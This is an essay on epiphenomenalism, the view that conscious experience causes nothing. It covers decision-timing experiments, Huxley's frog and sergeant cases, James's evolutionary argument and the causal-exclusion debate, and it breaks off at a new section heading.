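# Does Consciousness Cause Action? Epiphenomenalism and the Evidence from Decision Timing

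## What it means to say consciousness causes nothing

Epiphenomenalism is the view that the brain produces conscious experience, but that this experience has no effect on what the body does. If a person decides to lift a hand and is then asked why it went up, they will say something like "because I decided to". A physiologist will say that activity elsewhere in the brain triggered the motor areas, which sent nerve impulses that made the arm muscles shorten. The physiologist's explanation includes nothing about what the person was aware of, and an epiphenomenalist concludes that the awareness contributed nothing.

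The name "epiphenomenalism" comes from late nineteenth-century medicine, where, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an "epiphenomenon" was a symptom that accompanied a disease without contributing to it. The biologist T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which does not help move the train. Philosophers have argued about the idea since the 1870s. Since the 1980s, brain scientists have joined the debate by timing when people become aware of an intention to move and comparing that with earlier brain activity. The philosophers and the scientists often use the same word for different claims.

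People experience even a simple movement in different ways. In *When consciousness matters*, the philosopher Nahmias (2002) describes asking people to lift a finger spontaneously a few times and attend to the experience. Some felt themselves start the movement, others felt an urge come over them, and a few noticed a desire to move only after they had moved.

### Experience, intention and awareness

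Phenomenal experience is what it is like to have a toothache, see an afterimage or taste a lemon. Philosophers call the felt qualities of such experiences qualia.

Someone who intends to lift a hand is settled on lifting it. This is more than wanting to lift it, since people want many things they never set about doing. In *Free Will and the Unconscious Precursors of Choice*, Schlosser distinguishes proximal intentions, which come immediately before a movement and concern that movement, from distal intentions, which concern something further off, such as going to the cinema at the weekend.

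A conscious intention is one the person is aware of having, but people can also intend things without being aware of it. A driver who changes gear while talking intends to change gear but may never notice the intention. Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, use a model with two thresholds. As the brain prepares an action, its activity first reaches a level at which the person would acknowledge an intention if interrupted and asked. The person notices the intention without prompting only when the activity reaches a higher level. If the model is right, there are two correct answers to when an intention became conscious, and an experimenter has to decide which to measure.

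### Two claims under one name

Epiphenomenalism about experience is the claim that brain events cause conscious experiences, but the experiences have no physical effects. It applies to every experience, including toothaches and the feeling of deciding. Its main support is causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If this principle is true, non-physical experiences seem unnecessary for causing any physical event.

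The claim comes in more than one strength. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epiphenomenalism*, the philosopher William Robinson separates a version on which mental events have no effects at all from a version on which they may affect other mental events, so long as nothing physical ever follows. Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, defended something more modest still. Jackson argued that one can reasonably hold that the hurtfulness of a pain makes no difference to the physical world. Whether it makes a difference to other mental states Jackson left open, along with the question of whether mental states act on the body through their other properties. (Jackson, in *Postscript on Qualia*, later concluded that the 1982 paper's main argument for such qualities fails.)

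Epiphenomenalism about conscious intention is the narrower claim that being aware of an intention to act does not help to cause the act. Nahmias finds a claim of this kind in the psychologist Daniel Wegner's book *The Illusion of Conscious Will* and calls it "modular epiphenomenalism". One system in the brain produces behaviour, and a separate system interprets the behaviour and generates the experience of having willed it. The interpreting system works too late and has no route back into the producing system, so it cannot affect the action it represents. Consciousness still has effects on this view, since Wegner holds that the feeling of will helps people appreciate and remember which actions were their own. Nahmias thinks Wegner's evidence for the separate systems is inconclusive, but the position is coherent, and it is an empirical claim about how these systems are connected and when they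 operate.

Either claim can be true without the other. Even if the felt quality of deciding does nothing, the intention might still move the hand, because a brain can be in the state of intending something whether or not that state feels like anything. Awareness of the intention might matter too, if "awareness" means what philosophers call access consciousness, in which the person can report the intention, reason with it and plan around it. Mathieson, in *Psychological Epiphenomenalism*, defends a causal role for intentions that are conscious in this sense. But awareness can have this role only if it has a function as well as a felt quality. If awareness of an intention is only a felt experience, then epiphenomenalism about experience implies that it, like pains and tastes, causes nothing.

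Some conscious experiences could cause action even if the awareness of deciding to act does not. A toothache may send someone to the dentist, for example, even if the awareness of an immediate decision to reach for the telephone comes too late to move the arm.

The broader claim also has a difficult consequence that the narrower one avoids. As Robinson explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999), if pains cause people to believe they are in pain, and those beliefs cause them to speak, then pains indirectly have physical effects. An epiphenomenalist about experience therefore has to deny one of those links, and so has to deny that anybody ever says "that hurts" because of how it feels. An epiphenomenalist about conscious intention doesn't have to deny either link. The experiments in fact rely on reports. When participants state when they felt an intention,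 researchers ordinarily assume that the feeling had something to do with the statement. Robinson therefore judges that the experimental findings have less far-reaching implications than the philosophical arguments. The experiments concern the link between awareness and non-verbal behaviour, and were not designed to show that awareness plays no part in producing reports of itself.

### The barometer and the storm

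People would still see their hand move after they decided to move it under a quite different causal arrangement. Yet most people are confident that the decision causes the movement because they experience one following the other thousands of times a day.

Suppose a brain event, P1, causes both an experience, M, and a later brain event, P2, which leads to a muscle contraction. M itself causes nothing. If M and P2 have no other causes, P2 will always follow M, so a person who can observe only the experience and the movement will naturally think the experience caused the movement. Someone who believes that experience affects the body would say instead that P1 causes M and M causes P2, which predicts the same sequence of events.

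The standard example is a barometer, whose reading regularly falls before a storm without causing it. The fall and the storm are independent effects of a drop in atmospheric pressure. Papineau (1978) used a version of this case against what was then the orthodox account of causation, on which a cause is one of a set of conditions that are jointly just sufficient for the effect. Given enough moisture in the air and an instrument that no one has tampered with, the barometer's fall belongs to such a set, so the account wrongly counts it as a cause of rain. Jackson's example is a Western in which Lee Marvin's fist moves on the screen and John Wayne's head then jerks in the same direction. The film and the projector produce both images, although the first seems very clearly to cause the second.

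In some bodily reactions, the feeling does seem not to cause the movement. A person who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away before the pain arrives, so the pain cannot have caused the withdrawal. Robinson notes that this shows only that withdrawal does not need pain as a cause, and that pain may still cause withdrawal on less urgent occasions. An epiphenomenalist can propose that the milder cases work the same way and that people fail to notice it, but the stove example does not prove this.

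It may be true that if the person had not felt the decision, the hand would have stayed on the table, but this is not enough to establish that the feeling caused the movement. Robinson compares the feeling to a barometer, which falls before a storm but does not cause it. It may still be true that if the barometer had not fallen, there would have been no storm, because a working barometer stays up only when the pressure does.

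The philosopher David Lewis had reason to resist that reply, since he had built a theory of causation on such statements in *Causation* (Lewis, 1973). In that theory, one actual event depends causally on another if it would not have occurred had the other not occurred. Lewis judged these statements by comparing possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might have gone. "If A were true, C would be true" holds when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C (or, trivially, when A is impossible).

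Common causes raise a difficulty for this theory, which Lewis called the problem of epiphenomena. If the laws of nature and the circumstances guarantee that P1 produces M, then it seems that without M, P1 would not have occurred, and neither would P2. P2 would then depend on M, which is the wrong result. Lewis denied that P1 would have been absent. He held that in the smallest departure from what actually happened, everything stays the same until just before M was due, including P1, and then P1 fails to produce M, in a small violation of law. P2 still happens in that case. Similarly, if the barometer had shown a higher reading, the pressure would have been the same and the barometer would have been faulty.

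Robinson accepts the sentence but denies that it proves causation, while Lewis holds the past fixed and rejects the sentence. For the hand on the table, the two views have much the same practical result. To tell whether the experience caused the movement, we would need to know whether the movement would still have happened if P1 had occurred without the experience, and everyday life never provides that comparison. A barometer is easier to test because we can jam the needle and see that the storm still arrives. Nobody knows how to block the feeling of deciding while leaving the brain events that produce it unchanged, and if the feeling is one of those brain events, it is doubtful that the idea makes sense. The barometer example removes a bad argument that awareness has causal power, but it doesn't show that awareness is like a barometer.

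### What a timing experiment can test

Timing can also be evidence about whether consciousness causes action, because an event cannot start a process that has already begun. The physiologist Benjamin Libet applied this reasoning in experiments on the readiness potential, a slow electrical shift in the brain before self-initiated movements. He found that the shift began before people reported wanting to move. If the shift marks the beginning of the process that ends in the movement, and if the reports are accurate, then awareness did not start the process. Critics have disputed both conditions.

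Even if the argument from decision timing holds, it shows only that consciousness does not start an action. Somebody who jumps into a rolling car did not set it moving, but can still steer, accelerate or brake. Awareness that arrives after the brain has begun to prepare a movement, but before the muscles contract, might likewise alter the movement, sustain it until it is complete, or stop it. Researchers call this last possibility a veto, and Libet believed in it. *Free will beyond confusion* (2026) gives the example of someone who feels the desire to pour a glass of juice over another person's sweater but does not do it.

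The few tenths of a second before a movement leave time for a conscious veto, but further evidence is needed to show that awareness stops the movement, because the decision to stop could also begin unconsciously.

Participants in these experiments have agreed beforehand to make a certain movement at some point within a certain period. Nahmias and Schlosser both point out that this earlier conscious decision, the distal intention, seems to help cause the movement, since participants would not make it otherwise. The decision does not fix the exact moment. The clock times the proximal intention, which is the intention to move now, so a finding that it comes late does not show that the distal intention has no effect. Pacherie, a philosopher of action, goes further and argues that there are several forms of intention with different and complementary roles. If so, no single measurement could settle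 what all of them do.

Awareness that comes too late cannot have started an action, but awareness that comes early enough may still not have caused it, just as a barometer falls before a storm without causing it. Huang and colleagues interrupted 51 people as they typed lists of words, and estimated that conscious intentions emerged more than a second before typing began. This counts against the view that awareness of an intention always comes at the last moment, but it is compatible with epiphenomenalism about experience, because P1 can produce M at any time before it produces P2. No result about when an experience occurs could refute or establish epiphenomenalism about experience.

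### Determinism and free will

Discussions of these experiments easily turn to determinism, which is a separate issue. Lewis defines determinism as the claim that no two possible worlds can match exactly up to some time and then diverge without a violation of the laws of nature. In a deterministic world events still cause other events, and a conscious intention could be one of the causes, even though the past and the laws fix both the intention and its result. Conversely, awareness could cause nothing even in an indeterministic world.

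We should expect intentions to have causes in the brain. Nahmias observes that only a dualist, someone who thinks the mind is non-physical, has reason to expect awareness without earlier brain activity. Schlosser argues that the challenge to conscious causation arises because unconscious activity *specific to the coming movement* precedes the conscious intention, which suggests that awareness may only accompany a process that would have finished anyway.

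The claim that consciousness causes nothing bears on free will only with a further premise about what free will requires. Libet thought that free will, as commonly conceived, requires the power to start actions consciously, so he took the results to call for a more modest conception based on the power to veto them. Schlosser, who takes Libet's challenge more seriously than most of its critics do, holds that free will requires the ability to do otherwise and the absence of constraints such as coercion, but not the power to start actions consciously. On his account, a person could act freely even if every conscious intention to move came after the brain had begun preparing the movement.

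## Conscious automata and the argument from evolution, 1870 to 1890

Victorian writers called epiphenomenalism about experience "automatism" or the "conscious automaton theory". An automaton is a machine that runs by itself once wound up. On this theory, people and animals are automata that also happen to have feelings.

The philosopher Shadworth Hodgson stated the theory early. Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, quotes him as writing in 1865 that one state of consciousness does not produce the next, because the brain produces both. Hodgson's *The Theory of Practice* followed in 1870. *Where's the action?*, a modern essay, summarises his view as holding that neural events form their own causal chain, whatever conscious states accompany them. The theory therefore covered thoughts as well as movements. On this view, when sadness follows a failed hope, one brain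 event has caused another and each has produced its own feeling, so the failed hope has not caused the sadness.

Huxley made the theory famous with an address in Belfast in 1874, *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*. He began with Descartes, who had held that animals are machines without consciousness. Huxley agreed that they are machines but doubted that they lack consciousness. He reasoned that complex things in nature seldom appear suddenly, and that other animals have a less developed form of the brain region on which human consciousness seems to depend, so they probably feel something.

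The mathematician W. K. Clifford, in *Body and Mind*, a lecture of the same year, supported Huxley on different grounds. He argued that the physical world "gets along entirely by itself", with mechanical conditions accounting for every step between light entering the eye and the hand moving. This is close to what philosophers now call causal closure. Clifford admitted that nobody could disprove that the mind adds a little energy somewhere in the brain, too little to measure, but he thought there was no more reason to believe it than to believe in a sky-blue peacock on the far side of the moon. Both men denied that feelings move the body, but Clifford was not quite an epiphenomenalist. Huxley held that the brain produces sensation much as hammering an iron rod produces heat, while Clifford held that mental and physical facts run in parallel and neither interferes with the other.

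Clifford apparently expected all reasonable people to accept automatism soon. This surprised a correspondent whose letter, *Human Automatism*, appeared in The Spectator in December 1874. He had believed the doctrine for several years but could count on one hand the men he knew who both understood and accepted it.

### The frog and the sergeant

Huxley's evidence came mostly from damaged nervous systems. A man with a severed spinal cord cannot feel or move his legs, but they still draw up when someone tickles the soles of his feet. Huxley concluded that the part of the cord below the injury works without consciousness, in frogs as well as in humans.

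If an experimenter severs a frog's spinal cord and dabs acetic acid on its side below the cut, the frog lifts the leg on that side and wipes the acid off. If the experimenter holds that leg still, the frog eventually reaches across with the other one.

Huxley also described frogs that had lost only the front division of the brain, repeating experiments by the physiologist Goltz. Such a frog may live for months or even years, but it sits still unless disturbed and will starve rather than feed itself. If someone slowly tilts the hand it is sitting on, it creeps up to the edge, balances there, and climbs over until it is secure on the other side. When something irritates its back, it jumps forward and avoids a book standing between it and the light.

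Huxley found a human parallel in a case that the French physician Mesnet had just published. At the battle of Bazeilles, a bullet had fractured the skull of a sergeant known only as F. He recovered from a long paralysis, but every fifteen to thirty days he passed into an abnormal state for fifteen to thirty hours. During these episodes he walked about, ate, smoked and dressed as usual. Pins and strong electric shocks produced no sign of pain, and he drank vinegar as readily as water.

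In one episode the sergeant sat down to write to his general, recommending himself for a medal. Mesnet pulled away the top sheet of paper as he wrote, and the sergeant carried on from the same point on the sheet below. Mesnet kept doing this until the sergeant signed a sheet that was otherwise blank. The sergeant then looked up to the top of the page as if rereading the letter, moving his lips with each word and writing corrections where the missing words would have been.

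Huxley argued from these cases that a frog swims and jumps as well without consciousness as with it, so there is no reason to think that its volition, if it has any, contributes to the movement. He extended this reasoning to people. What we call volition, he held, is "not the cause of a voluntary act" but a symbol in consciousness of the brain state that causes the act. He thought this left free will intact, because a greyhound chasing a hare is free as long as nothing stops it doing what it wants, even if it is a machine.

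The conclusion goes well beyond the cases, partly because Huxley could not show, as he admitted, that the frog or the sergeant was unconscious. He used the frog to make the sergeant's unconsciousness plausible, and the paralysed man to make the frog's plausible. His contemporary G. H. Lewes argued instead that the spinal cord must feel something too, because its actions look as sensible as those of the upper brain, which feeling seems to guide.

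Even if Huxley was right about the frog, his experiments show only that wiping off acid does not require consciousness. Consciousness could still affect movement when it is present, just as a pilot can still steer an aircraft that is able to fly level on autopilot. Clifford's own lecture contains a reason to take this possibility seriously. He described an experiment by the Dutch physiologist Donders, who timed a man pressing a key at a signal. The man took longer when the signal also determined which hand he should use. Clifford inferred that a message can pass from eye to hand by a nearly direct route or by a longer loop through the cerebral hemispheres, and that we deliberate only when it takes the loop. If so, we can learn little about movements that use the loop by studying movements that use the direct route.

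The injured frog and the sergeant also did less than healthy frogs and people do. The frog starved beside its food. The sergeant corrected a blank page, and when he wanted a light for his cigarette he ignored a burning match in front of his eyes. These failures are consistent with consciousness normally affecting behavior, but they don't show that it does. The frog had lost a large piece of brain along with whatever consciousness it had, and the missing tissue alone may explain its failure.

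Habits raise a similar problem. The physiologist William Carpenter, in *On the Doctrine of Human Automatism* (1875), agreed that a man may go on walking while thinking about something else, but pointed out that the man can stop whenever he chooses. An automatist will reply that a brain event made him stop.

Huxley's cases do support the weaker claim that we have no proof consciousness does anything, and he often put the point in roughly those words. Greenwood (2010), in *Whistles, bells, and cogs in machines*, doubts that Huxley was ever an epiphenomenalist in the metaphysical sense. On Greenwood's reading, Huxley made an empirical claim about consciousness, not about everything mental, and based it on cases of purposive behaviour without consciousness. Better evidence could have overturned such a claim.

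### James's case that consciousness is useful

In *Are We Automata?* (1879), the American psychologist and philosopher William James wrote that Huxley's theory makes feeling a passenger "allowed to remain on board, but not to touch the helm". James did not think general principles could settle whether the theory was true. People trained in laboratories liked to keep feelings out of their physical explanations, and other people liked to think of the world as a single connected whole, but he considered both preferences matters of taste. He proposed to look for circumstantial evidence instead. He argued that consciousness has evolved slowly, as useful organs do, and that it can be useful only if it has effects.

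James started with what he took to be a defect in complicated brains. A frog without its cerebral hemispheres behaves predictably, croaking once for every pinch under the arms, while nobody can predict what an intact frog will do. The hemispheres respond to very slight differences in the surroundings, which lets the animal adapt to many more situations. But James thought that such a sensitive organ would often produce the wrong response, and he compared its performances to throws of dice.

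He then asked what consciousness seems to do, and answered that it selects. Much of *Are We Automata?* lists examples. We see a table top as square, although its image in the eye usually has two acute and two obtuse angles. Of four men who tour Europe together, one comes home remembering costumes and pictures, and another remembers prices and drainage. A drinker can think of a glass as medicine, as only lager, or as a case of drunkenness, and what he does depends on which description he keeps in mind. Combining the two parts of his argument, James suggested that attention might strengthen the nerve processes that serve the animal's interests and inhibit the others. Consciousness would then load the dice, although it could only choose among possibilities that the brain had already supplied.

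This would also explain when consciousness is most vivid. A practised movement hardly enters awareness, whereas someone hesitating before a dangerous leap is painfully conscious. If consciousness is there to help with uncertain choices, this is where it ought to appear. It also follows that routine movements, which made up most of Huxley's evidence, are a poor place to look for its effects. (James added that brains often recover functions after injury, as if something were guiding the repair, but he warned in a footnote against pressing this point too hard.)

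I don't think anyone should be surprised that epiphenomenalists were unmoved.

 

An epiphenomenalist can accept nearly all of these observations. A hard choice presumably takes more brain activity than a habit does, and the extra activity could both settle the choice and produce the vivid feeling. James anticipated this objection. He replied that if attention merely followed the strongest nerve process, we would not struggle to get rid of a tedious tune, and people with murderous impulses would not take themselves to asylums for protection. But these examples show only that something opposes the impulse, and another brain process could be doing so. James also conceded that we might learn that the unstable brain acts appropriately on average. It would then lack the defect that consciousness was supposed to remedy.

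### Pleasure, pain and survival

James had a stronger argument. Things that benefit an animal, such as food when it is hungry, rest when it is tired and an unbroken skin, are generally pleasant, while harmful things, such as burns, wounds, starvation and suffocation, are unpleasant. Natural selection can explain this pattern if feelings affect behaviour, because an animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and drown within minutes. If feelings have no effects, an animal would behave the same way whatever it felt, and James could not see why burning should not be a delight and breathing an agony.

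Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Beneficial things mostly feel pleasant, and harmful things mostly feel unpleasant.
2. If pleasantness and unpleasantness had no effects on behaviour, nothing would explain this match.
3. If they do have effects on behaviour, natural selection explains it.
4. So the hypothesis that they have effects is better than the hypothesis that they have none.

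There are exceptions, such as drunkenness, which many people enjoy even though it is harmful. James thought these involved experiences that were either not vital or not universal. He repeated a remark by the physiologist Fick that if the rivers ran with alcohol, either everybody would hate it or our nerves would have adapted to it.

Breathing was a harder case for James. We barely feel it until something obstructs it, and then it becomes agonising, so the agony might be only a sign that a nervous discharge has met an obstacle. James replied that hunger and sleepiness do not fit this description. He also suggested that breathing may have become automatic because conscious feeling guided it in earlier generations. That suggestion relied on the inheritance of acquired habits, which most naturalists of his day accepted but biologists later abandoned.

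### What natural selection acts on

The biologist George Romanes also argued from evolution in 1882, but philosophers now most often cite a version from 1977. In *The Self and Its Brain*, written with the neuroscientist John Eccles, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that Huxley, a leading Darwinian, held a view of evolution that clashed with his epiphenomenalism. He said a Darwinian should treat the mind as something like a bodily organ that evolved because it helped animals survive. Pain can serve as a warning, for example, and conscious foresight lets an animal compare the likely results of several moves. But an epiphenomenalist has to say that when a man reads a book, only the changes in his brain affect what he does later, not the experience of reading. Popper argued that this gives experience no biological function and so leaves its evolution unexplained, an objection he thought decisive.

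The argument from evolution is not decisive, because natural selection can preserve a useless trait that comes with a useful one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, muscles cause behaviour and neural events cause the muscles to contract, so selection can favour some kinds of neural event over others. If those events also produce experiences, the experiences will spread along with them. James himself accepted by-products of this sort, and thought that seasickness and the love of music were accidental effects of how the nervous system is built.

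This reply may explain why experience exists, given that certain brain events produce it, but it does not yet explain why experiences match what is good and bad for us. Klein thinks the match is too good to be a by-product. James regarded the fear of heights as a by-product because it varies greatly between people and does more harm than good. By contrast, almost everyone finds a broken limb worse than a pulled hair, and the worse feeling usually goes with the greater danger. There are also many distinct kinds of discomfort, each tied to its own bodily condition, such as thirst, a sprain or a fever. Biologists ordinarily take this sort of complexity and precision as evidence of selection. For example, they concluded that the pecten, a structure in birds' eyes, was an adaptation because it was so intricate, before they had a good account of what it did.

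Robinson answers that selection did produce the match, but by acting on the brain. He distinguishes neural events in sensory systems, which produce sensations such as the taste of ripe fruit, from events in a reward system, which make the animal continue or repeat whatever behaviour led to them. Both kinds affect what the animal does, so selection can act on how they are connected. An animal whose reward system responded to suffocation would soon die, while one whose system responded to food would do well. Over time, the sensory events that signal something beneficial would come to set off the reward system.

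Robinson then proposes that the word "pleasure" refers to whatever effect the reward system has in consciousness. If so, pleasure will accompany beneficial things without having to cause anything itself, because the reward events that cause it already accompany them. The same reasoning applies to displeasure. An animal could enjoy being burned only if its reward system responded to burning, and such an animal would not survive long.

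The neural half of this answer is plausible and explains a good deal, but the definition is a problem. If a creature had a brain exactly like ours, but its reward events produced the feeling we know as agony, it would still eat when hungry and pull its hand out of the fire. Robinson's definition would require us to call its agony "pleasure", but James was asking about the feeling, not the word. Selection could never have eliminated such a creature, because by hypothesis the feeling does not affect its behaviour. The epiphenomenalist therefore has to accept as a basic fact that reward events feel good.

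Robinson's best defence is that other theories face much the same problem. Interactionists believe that non-physical experiences affect the body, and they explain the match between pain and harm by saying that pain makes animals avoid things. But if the laws connecting experience to behaviour could have been different, harmful things might have felt pleasant and pleasure might have made animals retreat. Animals would then have survived just as well as they do now. Robinson credits this point to the philosopher Joseph Corabi.

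Physicalists, who hold that experiences are physical events, might say that pleasantness is a certain neural property. Even if this is true, we cannot work it out by reasoning alone. As far as we can tell, the same neural property might have turned out to be painfulness, with the neurons behaving exactly as they do now. Robinson still considers James's argument "formidable", because epiphenomenalists must either explain the match or show that their rivals cannot explain it.

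The rivals could respond by denying that the reversed world is possible. Mørch, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, proposes that experiences have causal powers because of how they feel, so that pain by its nature makes a creature try to avoid it. Selection could then explain why harmful things hurt. Wright (2024) argues that this works only if the self has causal powers too. Zietsch (2024), in *Resolving the evolutionary paradox of consciousness*, uses associative learning to explain why sensations seem so well adapted, including why we hear pitches as ordered from low to high but do not see hues that way. Zietsch regards this account as compatible with physicalism and dualism, but not with epiphenomenalism.

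All of these proposals give pain and pleasure some influence over behaviour, but they leave open whether awareness of an intention helps to start a movement.

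## The argument from physical causation and its critics, 1970 to 2025

Clifford's claim that the physical world gets along by itself has had more lasting influence than Huxley's evidence from frogs. Since about 1970, philosophers who take epiphenomenalism about experience seriously have mostly done so because of causal closure. They call their argument from closure the exclusion argument, because it concludes that the physical causes of a movement exclude any mental ones.

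Baysan, in *Rejecting Epiphobia*, uses the example of Hilda, who touches a hot stove. Her hand jerks away by reflex, but a moment later she decides to run cold water over it, and does so. Each of these claims about Hilda is plausible, but they cannot all be true:

1. Her pain causes her hand to move to the tap.
2. Her pain is distinct from every physical event, including the events in her brain.
3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause (causal closure).
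4. Bodily movements do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes.

The third claim implies that some physical event, presumably in Hilda's brain, is enough to move her hand. The second implies that this event is not her pain. If the pain also moves her hand, the movement has two causes, each sufficient on its own, and the same is true whenever anyone acts because of a feeling. The fourth claim rules this out. We can restore consistency by giving up any one of the four claims, and each choice leads to a different position.

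| Claim given up | Resulting position |
|---|---|
| Pain causes the movement | Epiphenomenalism about experience |
| Pain is distinct from every physical event | Reductive physicalism: pain is a physical state |
| Causal closure | Interactionist dualism: non-physical experiences change what the brain does |
| Movements do not regularly have two sufficient causes | Overdetermination: the pain and the brain event each suffice |

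Some writers defend closure by appealing to the conservation of energy. They argue that if a non-physical mind moved the body, energy would have to appear in the brain from nowhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) explains that this is hard to establish because the conservation laws do not specify what kinds of energy exist, so a mental kind could obey them. C. D. Broad also suggested in 1925 that a mind could redistribute the brain's energy without adding to it.

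The record of the sciences is better evidence for closure. Physicists have explained a vast range of physical events without needing to posit mental causes, and neurophysiologists have done much the same. This evidence is inductive, and physiologists are a long way from tracing every step between a burn and a decision to turn on a tap. But interactionists have to hold that somewhere along the way neurons fire, or fail to fire, when the physical conditions don't account for it, and nobody has found where this happens.

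Few philosophers give up the fourth claim. Two members of a firing squad may each fire a fatal shot, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if every human action had two independent causes. Eugene Mills defended this view in 1996. It requires that Hilda's hand would have moved if the brain event had occurred without the pain, and also if the pain had occurred without the brain event. The second condition is hard to believe, because a hand moves only when motor nerves fire, and the pain would have to set them off on its own. The view also gives up most of what made mental causation attractive, because if the brain event would have moved the hand anyway, Hilda's pain made no difference to what she did.

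### From closure to materialism

Papineau uses nearly the same premises to argue for materialism, the view that mental events are physical. He assumes that pains cause movements. Since those movements also have sufficient physical causes, and do not regularly have two separate causes, he concludes that pains must be physical events. An epiphenomenalist starts from the claim that pains are not physical and concludes that they do not cause movements. Both accept closure and deny regular overdetermination, so we cannot use the exclusion argument to decide between them. The choice depends on whether we have better reason to believe that pains cause movements or that pains are not physical.

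Papineau treats closure as a fairly recent empirical discovery. On his account, many nineteenth-century scientists still took special vital or mental forces seriously, and materialism became the usual view in the twentieth century because physiologists had looked inside cells and found no sign of these forces. If he is right, Clifford accepted closure before the evidence supported it.

Most philosophers are confident that pains cause our actions. Jerry Fodor wrote that if his itching did not cause his scratching, and his wants and beliefs did not cause what he did, then "it's the end of the world". He also coined "epiphobia" for the fear that one's own theory might imply epiphenomenalism. This confidence is poor evidence against epiphenomenalism, because epiphenomenalists predict the same sequence of experiences and movements. According to a University of Notre Dame handout, the philosopher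 David Chalmers responds to people who say that conscious states plainly have physical effects by asking how things would seem if epiphenomenalism were true.

Still, an epiphenomenalist needs some reason to think that pains are not physical in the first place.

### Mary, Fred and the zombies

In 1982, Jackson used a thought experiment to argue that there is more to know than physical information. He imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision from a black-and-white television. When she comes out and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like, even though she already had all the physical information.

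Jackson made the same point with an imaginary man called Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups that look as different to him as yellow and blue do to us. We could learn everything about Fred's eyes and brain and still not know what his extra colour looks like. Jackson said that if surgeons then found a way to give the rest of us Fred's visual system, people would be excited to find out.

Jackson thought that people resisted such arguments mainly because they assumed that qualia would have to affect the brain, a claim he found hard to make without sounding like a believer in fairies. Epiphenomenalism let him accept qualia without making that claim. He admitted that qualia then explained nothing, and that nobody understood how brains produced them. But he argued that evolution fitted us to understand what helps us survive, and qualia without effects would be irrelevant to survival.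 He compared us to intelligent sea slugs on the ocean floor, whose sciences work well there but might leave out a great deal. This may explain why we would not understand such qualia if they existed, but it gives us no extra reason to think they do.

Chalmers reached a similar point in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) by imagining zombies, which are exact physical duplicates of people but have no experiences. Chalmers doesn't believe that zombies exist. He argues that the idea contains no contradiction, that zombies are therefore possible, and that experience must be something over and above the physical facts. If the physical world is also causally closed, a zombie's actions have the same explanation as its conscious twin's. In lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011), Chalmers's zombie twin, "Zombie Dave", also writes *The Conscious Mind* and exclaims that consciousness is a mystery.

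Chalmers did not welcome this result. The slides quote the verdict that epiphenomenalism is coherent but "an inelegant view, producing a fragmented picture of nature". He had some sympathy, which grew over time, for an alternative that goes back to Bertrand Russell. Physics describes how matter behaves but perhaps not what it is in itself, and experience might be, or belong to, this inner nature. Experience would then be part of the physical causes of behaviour. William Robinson objects that the inner nature of a particle would presumably be present all the time, but no single quality is always present in us. He concludes that our sensations must be something else, and that it remains unclear whether they cause anything.

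Giving up closure might not avoid epiphenomenalism if Mary learns something non-physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Lewis's 1988 argument for this. Suppose that tasting Vegemite for the first time tells you which of two things, V1 or V2, the taste is like, and that no physical information could have told you. Then in one possibility V1 goes with a certain effect on the brain, and in another V2 goes with exactly the same effect under a different law. The two possibilities are physically identical, so it makes no physical difference which one is the case. Lewis took epiphenomenalism to be false, and concluded that there is no such non-physical information.

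Denis Robinson, a different philosopher from William Robinson, pointed out that one can say the same about a quark. Whatever a quark is like in itself, something else governed by suitably different laws would have given us the same physics. By Lewis's reasoning, the inner nature of all matter would be epiphenomenal, which seems to be a reason to doubt his argument. A brass key that opens a door still causes it to open, even if a steel key would have worked just as well.

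### Kim's argument against other physicalists

Jaegwon Kim, the philosopher most closely associated with the exclusion argument, aimed it at physicalists as well as dualists. Many physicalists hold that a mental property, such as believing that it is raining, is not identical to any one physical property, because the same belief could take different physical forms in different brains, and perhaps in creatures without brains like ours. They say that each of these physical states "realises" the belief. This view, called non-reductive physicalism, became popular because it seemed compatible with both physics and psychology.

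Kim asked what a belief adds to the physical causes of an action. When someone who believes it is raining picks up an umbrella, a physical state of that person's brain realises the belief, and that state is enough to move the arm. If the belief is a different property, it appears to add nothing to the causing of the movement. Non-reductive physicalists cannot avoid this problem by denying closure, as a dualist can, because accepting closure is close to what makes them physicalists.

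They usually deny that the two causes compete. Karen Bennett argued in 2003 that the firing-squad comparison fails, because either marksman could have fired without the other. If it is absolutely impossible for the brain state to occur without the belief, the two are not separate sufficient causes. Baysan reports the complaint that this reply dismisses the problem without explaining how a belief causes anything.

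Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson tried to explain how a belief and a brain state can both cause the same action. On their view, the causal powers of a belief are a subset of those of the brain state that realises it. The brain state can do many things that the belief cannot, such as produce a particular pattern on a scanner, but both can make someone reach for an umbrella. Similarly, when Gus steps on Lilian's toe, Gus and his foot both cause her pain, and nobody thinks that these causes compete. Kim objected that the comparison assumes that beliefs have causal powers, which the argument from physical causation had called into question.

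This is a fair objection to treating the subset view as a proof. The view still shows that physicalists can consistently accept closure and let beliefs cause movements, and it is most convincing for states that we can define by what they do. An intention to lift a hand is a good example, because we would hesitate to call a state that intention if it neither tended to make the hand go up nor stopped the person making plans to keep it down. The felt quality of a pain is much harder to define this way. In his later work Kim held that physicalists can account for beliefs and intentions by what they do, but cannot account for the intrinsic feel of an experience, which probably has no effects. On that view the exclusion argument supports epiphenomenalism about experience but leaves intentions able to cause actions.

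Baysan argues that even this result would do less harm than people fear. When a red brick breaks a window, its redness has nothing to do with the glass breaking. Similarly, Hilda's pain might make her go to the tap because of properties other than its painfulness. Her mental states would still have caused her action, so she would still have acted. But she would be wrong to say that she ran the water *because it hurt*. Baysan accepts this, remarking that we are often wrong about our reasons. That is true, but we are usually wrong about particular occasions, whereas this mistake would apply to every pain that anyone has ever tried to relieve.

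### Knowing that one is in pain

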